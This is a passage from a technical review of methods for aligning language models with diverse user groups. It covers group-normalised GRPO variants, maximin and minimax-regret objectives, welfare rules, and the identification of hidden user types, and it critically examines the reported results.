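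P-GRPO replaces the mean and standard deviation of the current set with those of all the rewards that preference group $p$ has given so far:

$$\tilde{A}_i^{\,p}=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p+\epsilon}$$

The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before training, the developer sorts users into preference groups. Each group starts with a count $n$, a mean $\mu$ and a sum of squared deviations $M$, all zero.
2. For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses for a user in group $p$, and the reward function scores them.
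3. Each new reward $r$ updates the group's record, where $\mu'$ is the new mean:

$$n\leftarrow n+1,\qquad \mu'=\mu+\frac{r-\mu}{n},\qquad M\leftarrow M+(r-\mu)(r-\mu'),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{M}{n-1}}$$

4. The updated mean and standard deviation give the response's advantage, which applies to every token (a word or part of a word) in it.
5. The policy takes an ordinary GRPO step, with the usual KL penalty and the usual cap on how far a token's probability can usefully move in one update.

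Step 3 is Welford's 1962 algorithm, which avoids storing old rewards. For rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, it gives a mean of 0.4 and an $M$ of 0.08, which makes the standard deviation 0.2. A standard deviation based on a handful of rewards is unreliable, and dividing by a very small one would make the advantages enormous. P-GRPO therefore has a warm-up phase, in which it uses statistics from the current batch for a group until that group has supplied a minimum number of rewards.

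Every past reward counts equally in $\mu_p$, so the mean lags behind an improving policy. If a group's rewards rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.7 during training, the running mean at the end would be 0.5. A response that earned 0.6 would then have a positive advantage, although it was below the policy's current average of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues show how the two advantages are related. Write $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ for the mean and standard deviation of the current set of responses. Leaving out $\epsilon$,

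$$\tilde{A}_i^{\,p}=\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat{A}_i+\frac{\mu_G-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The first term is GRPO's advantage, rescaled. The second is a correction that is the same for every response in the set. Suppose a group's past rewards have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and four new responses earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | Rescaled by 0.56 | Correction | P-GRPO advantage |
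|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.75 | +0.25 | +1.00 |

The correction is positive because these responses did better on average than the group's history. Wang and colleagues describe it as a signal of progress, but it is also positive whenever a prompt is easy.

In the algorithm they define, all $G$ responses answer one prompt for one user, so GRPO's mean already removes that user's reward level. The opening diagram in their paper suggests instead that GRPO compares an easy majority and a hard minority with one shared mean. The correction term is constant for each prompt, so it hardly changes the expected update. The main lasting difference is that P-GRPO divides by the group's usual reward spread, while GRPO divides by the spread for each prompt. Wang and colleagues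 argue that GRPO's divisor suppresses groups whose pass rates are very high or very low.

### Tests on films, books and music

Wang and colleagues trained three open language models, Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and P-GRPO. Their main test used MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The prompt gave a short profile, such as a man aged 25 to 34 who works as a programmer, and listed the films the person had recently watched. The model had to pick the next film from four candidates, three of which were random films the person hadn't watched. It received a reward of 1 for the right film and up to 0.1 for using the required format.

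To form the preference groups, the researchers applied k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to each person's age, gender and occupation, and asked for ten groups. They measured inequality as the difference in accuracy between the best-served and the worst-served group. For Qwen3-8B the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.90% | 12.47 points |
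| Within-batch stratification | 73.66% | 11.20 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.31% | 23.20 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.66% | 11.30 points |

Within-batch stratification compares rewards within each group, using only the current batch. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user's tastes, came close to P-GRPO in accuracy but had twice the gap. P-GRPO also learned faster than GRPO on all three models.

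The other three tests involved writing. For the first, Qwen3-32B invented songs in seven genres and reviewed them in the voices of seven personas, including a 65-year-old urban planner who loves jazz and a 13-year-old who loves pop. Each persona praised its own genre, panned one other genre and disliked the rest. The second test used 10,000 book reviews from Goodreads. The third used listening histories from KGRec, a music dataset, and the model had to describe the next song a person would play. Rewards came from ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording a text shares with a reference, here the real review or song description. The table shows ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

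| Dataset | How the groups were formed | Qwen3-8B, GRPO to P-GRPO | Gemma-2B, GRPO to P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic reviews | Seven personas | 0.608 to 0.627 | 0.604 to 0.613 |
| Goodreads | Star rating of the review | 0.608 to 0.614 | 0.553 to 0.553 |
| KGRec | Similar listening histories | 0.434 to 0.465 | 0.560 to 0.562 |

P-GRPO also had the higher ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, in all six comparisons. ROUGE-L, which measures longer shared sequences, fell slightly in three of them. The largest reported gain in ROUGE-2, on KGRec with Qwen3-8B, is uncertain because P-GRPO's score is 0.107 in the main table and 0.086 in the detailed one. The Goodreads test set, with about 5,000 reviews, is large enough to distinguish Qwen's gain of 0.006 from chance variation between reviews, but not Gemma's gain of less than 0.001.

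Two other language models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-2-27B, judged pairs of responses that were not labeled by method. Across three versions of the judging instructions, they chose P-GRPO's response in 67% to 75% of Goodreads pairs and 50% to 56% of KGRec pairs. GPT-OSS-120B chose P-GRPO's responses more often in every preference group on both datasets. Training did little damage to general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen3-8B's score moved by at most 0.06 percentage points, and Gemma-2B's fell by at most 0.6.

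### Do the group labels matter?

If P-GRPO works by comparing people with their own group, it should stop working when the groups are meaningless. Wang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens with Qwen3-8B by replacing a share of the group labels with random ones. In a separate test, they kept the labels intact and varied the number of groups.

| Setting | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
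|---|---|---|
| 10 groups, correct labels | 75.66% | 11.3 points |
| 25% of labels random | 75.16% | 11.7 points |
| 50% random | 74.28% | 12.0 points |
| 75% random | 73.93% | 18.7 points |
| All random | 72.03% | 18.4 points |
| 1 group | 72.99% | 10.1 points |
| 5 groups | 75.22% | 8.5 points |
| 20 groups | 75.66% | 6.9 points |
| 25 groups | 76.12% | 9.4 points |
| 30 groups | 74.67% | 16.9 points |
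| 50 groups | 74.09% | 26.9 points |

The accuracy results fit the theory well. Every setting with five to 25 correctly labelled groups scored above 75%, while GRPO, a single group and random groups all scored 73% or less. P-GRPO still kept more than 60% of its gain over GRPO when half the labels were random.

The gap is harder to interpret. It was 11.3 points with ten groups and 10.1 with one, although a single group protects nobody in particular. Wang and colleagues write that label errors push the gap back towards GRPO's level, but when at least 75% of the labels were random, it was about six points wider than GRPO's. They attribute the wide gaps at 30 and 50 groups to the groups being too small to learn from. Chance would also widen the gap if they measured accuracy on the same small groups, because the best and worst of fifty noisy numbers lie further apart than the best and worst of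 ten.

Two results in the table suggest that the gap is noisy. P-GRPO with a single group should behave almost the same as P-GRPO with ten random groups, because random groups have roughly the same mean and standard deviation. Yet their gaps were 10.1 and 18.4 points. Unless the researchers divided the users differently when they measured the two gaps, two nearly identical procedures differed by more than eight points, compared with an improvement of 1.2 points from GRPO to P-GRPO.

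Another test varied how distinct the synthetic personas were. As they became more alike, P-GRPO's reward fell from about 0.66 to 0.61. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method safely turns into ordinary GRPO when groups overlap. But they report no GRPO scores for these personas, so the reward may have fallen only because the writing task had changed.

### What the tests leave open

The MovieLens results are much better evidence of a gain in average accuracy than of a particular benefit to hard-to-satisfy users. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points while the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed by 1.2, so both groups shared nearly all of the improvement.

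Even the size of the accuracy gain is unclear. For the same model and dataset, with the same four candidates, a figure in the paper shows GRPO at 63.79% and P-GRPO at 65.77%, a gain of 2.0 points. The P-GRPO accuracy in the figure is lower than the GRPO accuracy in the tables, and the paper doesn't explain why the figure and tables differ. But the figure shows P-GRPO ahead at every number of candidates the researchers tried, up to eleven.

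The groups also didn't represent user types well. Age, gender and occupation may be related to taste in films, but two programmers in their thirties can like opposite things, and the k-means clustering didn't use viewing histories. The groups differed little in difficulty, too. Under GRPO, the best-served and worst-served groups were about 12 points apart, compared with 50 in the illustration of 0.8 and 0.3. If their pass rates were 77.5% and 65%, their standard deviations would be 0.42 and 0.48, so dividing by them would change the relative weight of the two groups by about 14%. It is hard to see how such a small adjustment could raise overall accuracy by several points, and the tables give only one accuracy for each setting, without error bars.

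On Goodreads, the groups were star ratings, so someone who gave one book a high rating and another a low one would belong to two groups. Only the synthetic personas were designed to have different preferences, and the same language model wrote both the songs and the opinions about them.

None of the rewards recorded whether a user was pleased with a response. In MovieLens, the users treated as hard to satisfy were those who were hard to predict. Because the three wrong candidates were random films, people who watch popular films were probably the easiest to predict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that the method treats group membership as fixed even though tastes can change, and that people on the border between two groups may get worse results.

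### Other ways to normalise by group

Within-batch stratification has a counterpart in work on search agents, which are language models that look things up before they answer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stratified GRPO*, noticed that GRPO compares attempts at a question that may have little in common. One attempt may answer from memory and another may run three searches. They sort the attempts at each question into strata by the number of searches, then normalise each reward within its stratum. If $\bar{R}_k$ is the mean reward in stratum $k$ and $\bar{R}$ the mean of all the attempts, then

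$$R_i-\bar{R}=(R_i-\bar{R}_k)+(\bar{R}_k-\bar{R})$$

The last term shifts every attempt in a stratum by the same amount, and stratification removes it. Removing it reduces the variance of the advantages, before any division by a standard deviation, by exactly the variance between the strata's means.

A stratum can be very small. An attempt that is alone in its stratum always has an advantage of zero, because its own reward is the mean. Zhu and colleagues therefore blend the stratified advantage with the ordinary one, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

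$$A_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,A_{\text{stratified}}+(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{GRPO}}$$

They trained two versions of the small model Qwen-2.5-3B and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The base version averaged 33.3% with GRPO, 36.7% with stratification alone and 41.6% with the blend. The version already trained to follow instructions averaged 29.2%, 39.9% and 40.5% with the same three methods, but its GRPO training collapsed, which makes the other two look better by comparison. Most of the gain came from questions that need several facts. Models trained with the blend learned to search about 2.5 times per question, while the base version trained with GRPO stayed at about one.

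These gains are much larger than P-GRPO's, but they don't carry over directly to user groups, because GRPO compares attempts from different strata with each other, whereas P-GRPO's users were already in separate comparisons. Grouping by user does avoid one drawback of grouping by number of searches. The policy chooses how many searches to run, and pure stratification doesn't reward it for moving from a poor search strategy to a better one, since every stratum has an average advantage of zero. A policy answering a given prompt doesn't choose its user, so grouping by user doesn't remove a reward for choosing well.

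P-GRPO does not appear to have been replicated independently. The closest parallel is a method called PARPO, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*. It trains assistants that use tools to plan someone's day or advise a merchant. PARPO splits the reward into general quality, which it normalises as GRPO does, and fit with the individual user's preferences. For the second part it keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ for each user $u$. Recent rewards count more than old ones, so the record lags less than P-GRPO's. The advantage is

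$$A_i^{\text{pers}}=\frac{R_i-b}{\sqrt{v_u}+\epsilon},\qquad b=\max\!\big(\bar{R},\;m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the current responses and $\gamma$ sets how much they may fall short of the user's history. Usually $b$ is just the current mean, as in GRPO. If a user normally gives 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 1, the baseline can't drop below 0.5. A set of responses averaging 0.4 would then mostly have negative advantages, even if one of them was the best of a bad lot. (The paper describes the rule as stopping the baseline from rising too far above the user's history, but a maximum stops it from falling too far below.)

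On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, the full system built on Qwen3-4B scored 0.771. Replacing PARPO with GRPO lowered the score to 0.723, and keeping the split reward but dropping the user's history lowered it to 0.725, so nearly all of PARPO's benefit over GRPO came from using the history. In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts also gave PARPO the highest average score. Their ratings are better evidence for the general idea than a reward based on word overlap. But Zhang and colleagues report averages over users, which can't show whether the users who were hardest to satisfy gained more than the others.

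Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, tackle that question more directly, with models that diagnose disease from medical images. A correct diagnosis earns 1 and a wrong one 0. They begin with GRPO's advantage and divide it by a factor that depends on the patient group's size $N$ and mean reward $\bar{r}$:

$$T=\sqrt{N}\,\bar{r}$$

The method applies a similar factor to each type of image, then rescales the whole batch. If two groups do equally well but one is a hundred times larger, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from about 1% to about 9%. If the groups are the same size but have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the second gets 2.7 times the weight of the first. Where patients' age and sex are missing, the method clusters cases by the rewards their sampled answers received.

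With the medical model QoQ-Med3-8B, the largest gap between demographic groups in F1, a score that balances missed diagnoses against false alarms, was 42.7% smaller than under GRPO (about 0.053 instead of 0.092). But GRPO was easy to beat here, since RLOO, a similar algorithm with no fairness adjustment, had a gap of 0.070.

EQPO gives extra weight to groups with low rewards, whereas P-GRPO tries to put every group on the same scale. If a reward of 1 means a correct diagnosis, a low average shows that the model is failing those patients. With star ratings, though, the same formula would give extra weight to anyone who rates strictly. Like EQPO, *APPA* (2026), a method for combining feedback from separate groups, favors groups with low rewards. It keeps a history of each group's rewards, as P-GRPO does, but gives the groups with the lowest past rewards the most influence over the next update.

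## The view that the worst-served group should come first

EQPO and *APPA* give extra weight to groups with low rewards but still take the other groups into account. Maximin judges a policy only by how well the worst-served group does.

The case for this rule is that a good average can hide a group that gets almost nothing. Zhong, Gao and colleagues give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). Half of the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. All three responses average 0.5, so a developer who looks only at the average could choose A and leave half the population with nothing. Maximin chooses B, which gives everybody 0.5.

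The case for putting the worst-served group first is strongest when a low reward means urgent need. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) mentions vaccine distribution, where vulnerable people need doses soonest. It also mentions programmes for maternal and child health, where researchers found that maximising the minimum reward gave better fairness guarantees. Chatbot users rarely have that much at stake, but a badly served group has no alternative if the developer offers only one policy.

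### What a pooled reward model gets wrong

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied maximin to language models. It starts with a theorem on why one reward model can't serve distinct groups. Suppose 80% of users choose response A over B 90% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 30% of the time. A single reward model trained on both groups averages these probabilities and predicts 78%, which is 12 points too low for the majority and 48 points too high for the minority.

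Let $\phi^*$ be the parameters of the pooled reward model, $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta(u)$ the group's share of the population. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{4D}$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward model's features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between their choice probabilities. The theorem extends this result from the reward model to the policy. It gives a lower bound on the gap between the value a group would get from a policy trained for that group alone and the value it gets from the shared policy. This bound rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

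Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it rules out only a shared policy that is ideal for every group. No method, including maximin, can provide one when the groups' ideal policies differ. The theorem is a good argument against ignoring groups, but it doesn't show that the worst-served group should come first.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, then trains the policy for whichever group is doing worst. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person. The method finds the groups by expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model with hidden categories:

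1. The developer chooses the number of groups and creates a reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's choices. It assigns the person to the model with the largest product.
3. It refits each reward model to the comparisons from the people assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

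For example, suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 to an annotator's three choices, and another assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.18, so the annotator joins the first model's group.

With a reward model $r_u$ for each group, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

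At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy using that group's reward model. As that group's average reward rises, another group may take its place as the lowest.

Identifying the worst-served group requires comparing reward levels across groups, but preference comparisons don't reveal those levels. The published algorithm doesn't set a common zero for the groups' rewards, so which group it treats as worst served could depend on arbitrary differences in how the rewards were fitted.

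### Majority and minority win rates

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, an early language model. In the simulated feedback, 80% of users wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. A compromise was easy to find because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment.

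A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers created three pairs of groups with different preferences and varied the ratio of majority to minority in the data for the pooled reward model. For one pair, the pooled model predicted the minority's choices correctly 70% of the time at a ratio of 1 to 1, 49% at 2 to 1, and 42% at 10 to 1. The EM algorithm sorted every user into the right group after four rounds.

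GPT-4 then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows how often the trained policy won, with the majority's figure before the minority's:

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Pooled reward, 1 to 1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| Pooled reward, 2 to 1 | 57.8%, 44.0% | 55.6%, 51.7% | 55.6%, 48.9% |
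| Pooled reward, 6 to 1 | 54.8%, 48.0% | 52.1%, 49.4% | 58.1%, 46.7% |
| Pooled reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

Averaged over the three pairs, the minority's win rate was 57% with MaxMin-RLHF and 45% with a pooled reward at 10 to 1, and the majority's win rate was no lower. But MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled reward at 1 to 1, where the minority's win rate was 53%. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. The experiments also didn't include a policy trained on the average of the two group reward models, so any improvement might come from learning a separate reward model for each group rather than from maximin.

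These early results come from simulated users and models that are now several generations old. Later work gives more support to keeping the groups' preferences separate than to maximin itself. Zhong and colleagues simulated 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Pooling everyone's comparisons led to a poor policy however much data they used, even when every party had equal weight. A policy trained to maximise the product of the parties' values beat the pooled policy both on average and for the worst-served party, so improving that party's outcome didn't require maximin.

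*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways to combine feedback from demographic groups whose data stay separate. On a ranking task, the best combination of reward and aggregation rule reached a fairness index of 0.95 and an average alignment score of 0.61. A baseline trained on population averages reached at most 0.89 and 0.50, but it had only supervised training, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the broader concern that methods designed for diverse users can still collapse several acceptable answers into one target.

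### From the average to maximin

Maximin and the average are two ends of one family of welfare rules, which economists call isoelastic. Zhong and colleagues use this family for multi-party RLHF, where the developer knows which party made each comparison and must choose one policy for all of them. If a policy gives the $M$ parties positive values $v_1,\dots,v_M$, its welfare is

$$W_\alpha(v)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{1}{M}\displaystyle\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha} & \alpha\le 1,\ \alpha\neq 0\\[2ex]\left(\displaystyle\prod_{m=1}^{M}v_m\right)^{1/M} & \alpha=0\end{cases}$$

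This is the plain average at $\alpha=1$ and the Nash rule at $\alpha=0$. Below zero, small values dominate the sum. At $\alpha=-1$, a value of 0.1 contributes 10, while a value of 0.9 contributes only 1.1. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, the rule approaches maximin, which counts only the smallest value.

The table applies the three rules to the easy user and the hard user from the earlier example, assuming the policy always gives the same answer. The last two columns show whether changing one user's rewards can change the choice.

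| Rule | Short | Mixed | Technical | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha=1$) | 0.50 | **0.53** | 0.48 | No | Yes |
| Nash ($\alpha=0$) | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.47** | Yes | No |
| Maximin ($\alpha\to-\infty$) | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.40** | Yes | Yes |

Multiplying one user's rewards by 3 multiplies every Nash product by 3, so the ranking of answers stays the same, but adding a constant can change it. If both users' rewards rise by 1, the product is 2.25 for the mixed answer and 2.17 for the technical one, so the Nash rule switches to the mixed answer. This matters because the formula needs positive values, which Zhong and colleagues guarantee by adding a constant to every reward. They point out that the choice of constant can change which policy is best.

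Maximin's choice can change when one user's rewards are shifted or rescaled. Earlier, adding 1 to the hard user's rewards made it choose the short answer. Tripling them instead makes it choose the mixed answer, because the technical answer would then give the hard user 1.20 and leave the easy user worst off at 0.55. A developer who uses maximin therefore needs to know the zero point and unit size of each group's reward scale.

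One variant of the Nash rule avoids both problems by subtracting a fallback value from each party's value before multiplying. Shifting or rescaling a party's rewards changes the fallback value in the same way, so the rule's choice stays the same. If each user's fallback is the answer that user likes least, the rule chooses the mixed answer, because it is the only one that both users prefer to their fallback. But the developer has to justify the choice of fallback.

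Mandal and Gan reject maximin for another reason. Suppose a fourth answer gave the easy user 0.70 and the hard user 0.40. It would be better than the technical answer for one user and no worse for the other, yet maximin would rank the two answers equally. A developer can fix this by breaking ties in favour of the next-worst-off user. Maximin also fails another of Mandal and Gan's four axioms, which requires the order of two policies to depend only on the ratios between the values they give each user. They prove that only the Nash rule satisfies all four. However, anyone who accepts the axiom about ratios has already accepted that a user's units shouldn't matter.

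The Nash rule guarantees each of $n$ users at least $1/n$ of what they would get under maximin, which is half with two users but only 5% with twenty. Under Zhong and colleagues' assumptions, the upper bound on the loss from limited data shrinks at the same rate for the average, Nash and maximin as the developer collects more data, so their bounds give no reason to choose Nash over maximin or the reverse.

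The choice of $\alpha$ can change which answer wins. In the two-user example, the mixed answer wins when $\alpha$ is above about 0.31, and the technical answer wins below that. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in $\alpha$ can produce very different policies. They suggest computing a small set of policies so that, for every value of $\alpha$, at least one achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible welfare. In a public-health problem, three policies were enough to guarantee 60%. Staff could then compare how each policy affected people of different ages and levels of education, instead of debating the value of $\alpha$.

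### When the worst-served group has a low ceiling

Under maximin, the worst-off group is the one with the lowest reward, regardless of how much higher that reward could be. In the two-user example, the easy user is never the worst off, so maximin selects the technical answer whatever the easy user prefers. Compared with the mixed answer, the technical answer lowers the easy user's reward by 0.25 and raises the hard user's by 0.15.

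The exchange would be far worse if the mixed answer gave the hard user 0.39 instead of 0.25. Maximin would still select the technical answer, which would give the hard user only 0.01 more and the easy user 0.25 less. The same problem arises in a recommender with many thrillers and few silent comedies. Fans of silent comedies will remain the worst-served group even when the system serves them as well as it can, so harm to thriller fans doesn't count under maximin unless it leaves them worse off than the silent-comedy fans.

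The same thing can happen during training with MaxMin-RLHF. If a group's reward can't rise any further but is still the lowest, the algorithm keeps selecting that group for every update. The other groups then improve only if their preferences happen to overlap with that group's.

Some egalitarians would accept this result because they think hard-to-please users are owed more. But a low limit on how satisfied users can be is not in itself a reason to spend effort on them when it doesn't help.

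### Minimising the largest regret

The usual reply is to judge each group against what it could have had. A group's regret is the gap between its reward ceiling and the reward that the chosen policy gives it. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

| | Short | Mixed | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy user's regret | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Hard user's regret | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
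| Largest regret | 0.30 | **0.15** | 0.35 |

This rule chooses the mixed answer. It still protects the hard user, who would lose 0.30 from the short answer, but it also takes the easy user's loss into account. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem concerns nearly the same quantity, the gap between a group's own best policy and the shared one, but their algorithm maximises the lowest reward instead of minimising the largest gap.

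To compute regret, a developer needs each group's reward function and the best reward the group could get, which usually means training a separate policy for each group. The developer doesn't need to know the zero point of a group's reward scale, because adding a constant to all the group's rewards raises its best and current rewards equally. Comparisons can therefore provide enough information to compute regret even when they don't provide enough for maximin.

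Minimax regret still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. If the easy user's rewards were more than three times as large, it would choose the short answer. It also depends on the estimate of each group's ceiling. If a group has supplied too little data to train a good policy, its ceiling will look low and its regret small, and the rule will give too little weight to a group that the developer could have served much better.

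Regret can also depend on answers that nobody receives. Suppose we add a joke answer that scores 1.20 with the easy user and 0 with the hard one. The easy user's ceiling rises to 1.20, which adds 0.30 to their regret for every other answer. The largest regret is now 0.30 for the short answer and 0.40 for both the mixed answer and the joke, so the system chooses the short answer instead of the mixed one.

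Both rules give people a reason to misreport their preferences. A group that can report reward levels gains influence under maximin by scoring everything low, and under minimax regret by exaggerating the differences between answers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such methods, including their own, do not necessarily reward honest answers, as Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025.

### Finding the user types first

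In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) combine minimax regret with a method for finding hidden user types. They train a separate policy for each type, then use these policies to train a shared one.

The first stage, EM-DPO, resembles the grouping in MaxMin-RLHF but lets an annotator belong partly to several types. If $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability that its policy implies for a choice, annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$ with weight

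$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

If the two types are of equal size, the annotator whose choices had products of 0.336 and 0.18 gets weights of 0.65 and 0.35. MaxMin-RLHF would put this person entirely in one group. EM-DPO uses the person's answers to train both policies in those proportions, so it assigns people to types less firmly when the evidence is weak.

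The second stage starts with equal weights for the types and trains a shared policy on everyone's data. It then measures each type's regret, raises the weights of types with large regrets, and trains again. The regret of type $k$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}\big[r_k\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_k\big]$$

where $\pi_k^*$ is the policy trained for that type. Because they use DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues recover reward differences from how far $\pi_k^*$ has moved from the starting model. Because $\pi_k^*$ also had to stay near that model, its reward may fall short of the type's true ceiling. The shared policy can then beat it, and the method counts the resulting negative regret as zero.

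Finding the types is harder than it looks. One anonymous comparison per person can't reveal the types any more than it can reveal the average reward, and Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose half of the population has rewards given by a vector $b$ of tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite tastes, $-b$. If the first half prefers one response by $z$, the second half prefers the other by $z$, and the chance that a random person chooses the first response is

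$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12$$

This holds for every pair, so the data look the same as if nobody had any preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that an even split may also arise because some people had to choose when they would have called the pair a tie or declined to answer.

Asking people to choose among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of the people give responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. In every pair, each response is still chosen half the time. But when people choose their favourite of the three, 44% choose A, 12% choose B and 44% choose C. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time, so B's low share indicates that the population is divided.

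The general theorem comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues, and Chidambaram and colleagues restate it for language models. If infinitely many people each choose once from three or more options, their choices identify the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features of the responses, that these features vary enough, that extreme tastes are rare enough, and that people's tastes don't affect which responses they see. Many varied binary comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

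Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer from each simulated user. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite personalities from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, but lowered it for the third from 65.1% to 63.4%. Policies trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 71% to 77%, so the types remained hard to recover. A choice among three options carries more information than a choice between two, which may explain some of the gain.

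In another test, 1,500 simulated users answered opinion-poll questions according to the distribution of answers in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. Finding hidden types helped little. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group, and by 1.3 for Pakistan, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

The shared policy did better on its own criterion, with a largest regret of 1.73 on the opinion data, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for a policy that sampled evenly from the separate policies. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Chidambaram and colleagues didn't train a maximin policy for comparison, so these results don't show how much the worst-served group loses, or the others gain, when a developer minimises the largest regret instead.

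## The view that users should be compared by rankings, not reward sizes

Minimax regret does not need the zero point of each group's reward scale, but like the plain average it assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. People who would compare users by rankings object that nobody can check this assumption, because feedback shows which behaviour a user prefers but not how one user's unit of satisfaction compares with another's. If doubling one user's rewards would change a method's choice, they argue, the method depends on something nobody has measured. They would therefore use only the order in which each user ranks the options.

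*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) argues that systems that learn rewards by watching people act should compare users by rankings, not reward sizes. A person's best course of action stays the same if all their rewards double or rise by 10, so even a system that observed their behaviour perfectly couldn't detect either change.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons also don't reveal a user's zero point, because they depend only on differences in reward. They can't separate how much a user cares from how consistently that user answers.

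Suppose the Bradley–Terry model gives each user a temperature $\tau$, which is higher for people who answer more erratically:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

A user with a reward difference of 2 and a temperature of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time, as does a user with a difference of 4 and a temperature of 2. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, gets a unique answer by requiring the weights in each user's reward function to add up to 1, but this is a convention and doesn't measure how much the user cares.

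When people share the same rewards, we can separate how consistently each person chooses from how much they value the items. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) fits one set of rewards to all crowd workers, plus a reliability score for each. If one worker picks the better of two items 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time, the second must be twice as reliable, because the reward difference is the same for both. If users' rewards can differ, the second might instead care twice as much about the difference between the items.

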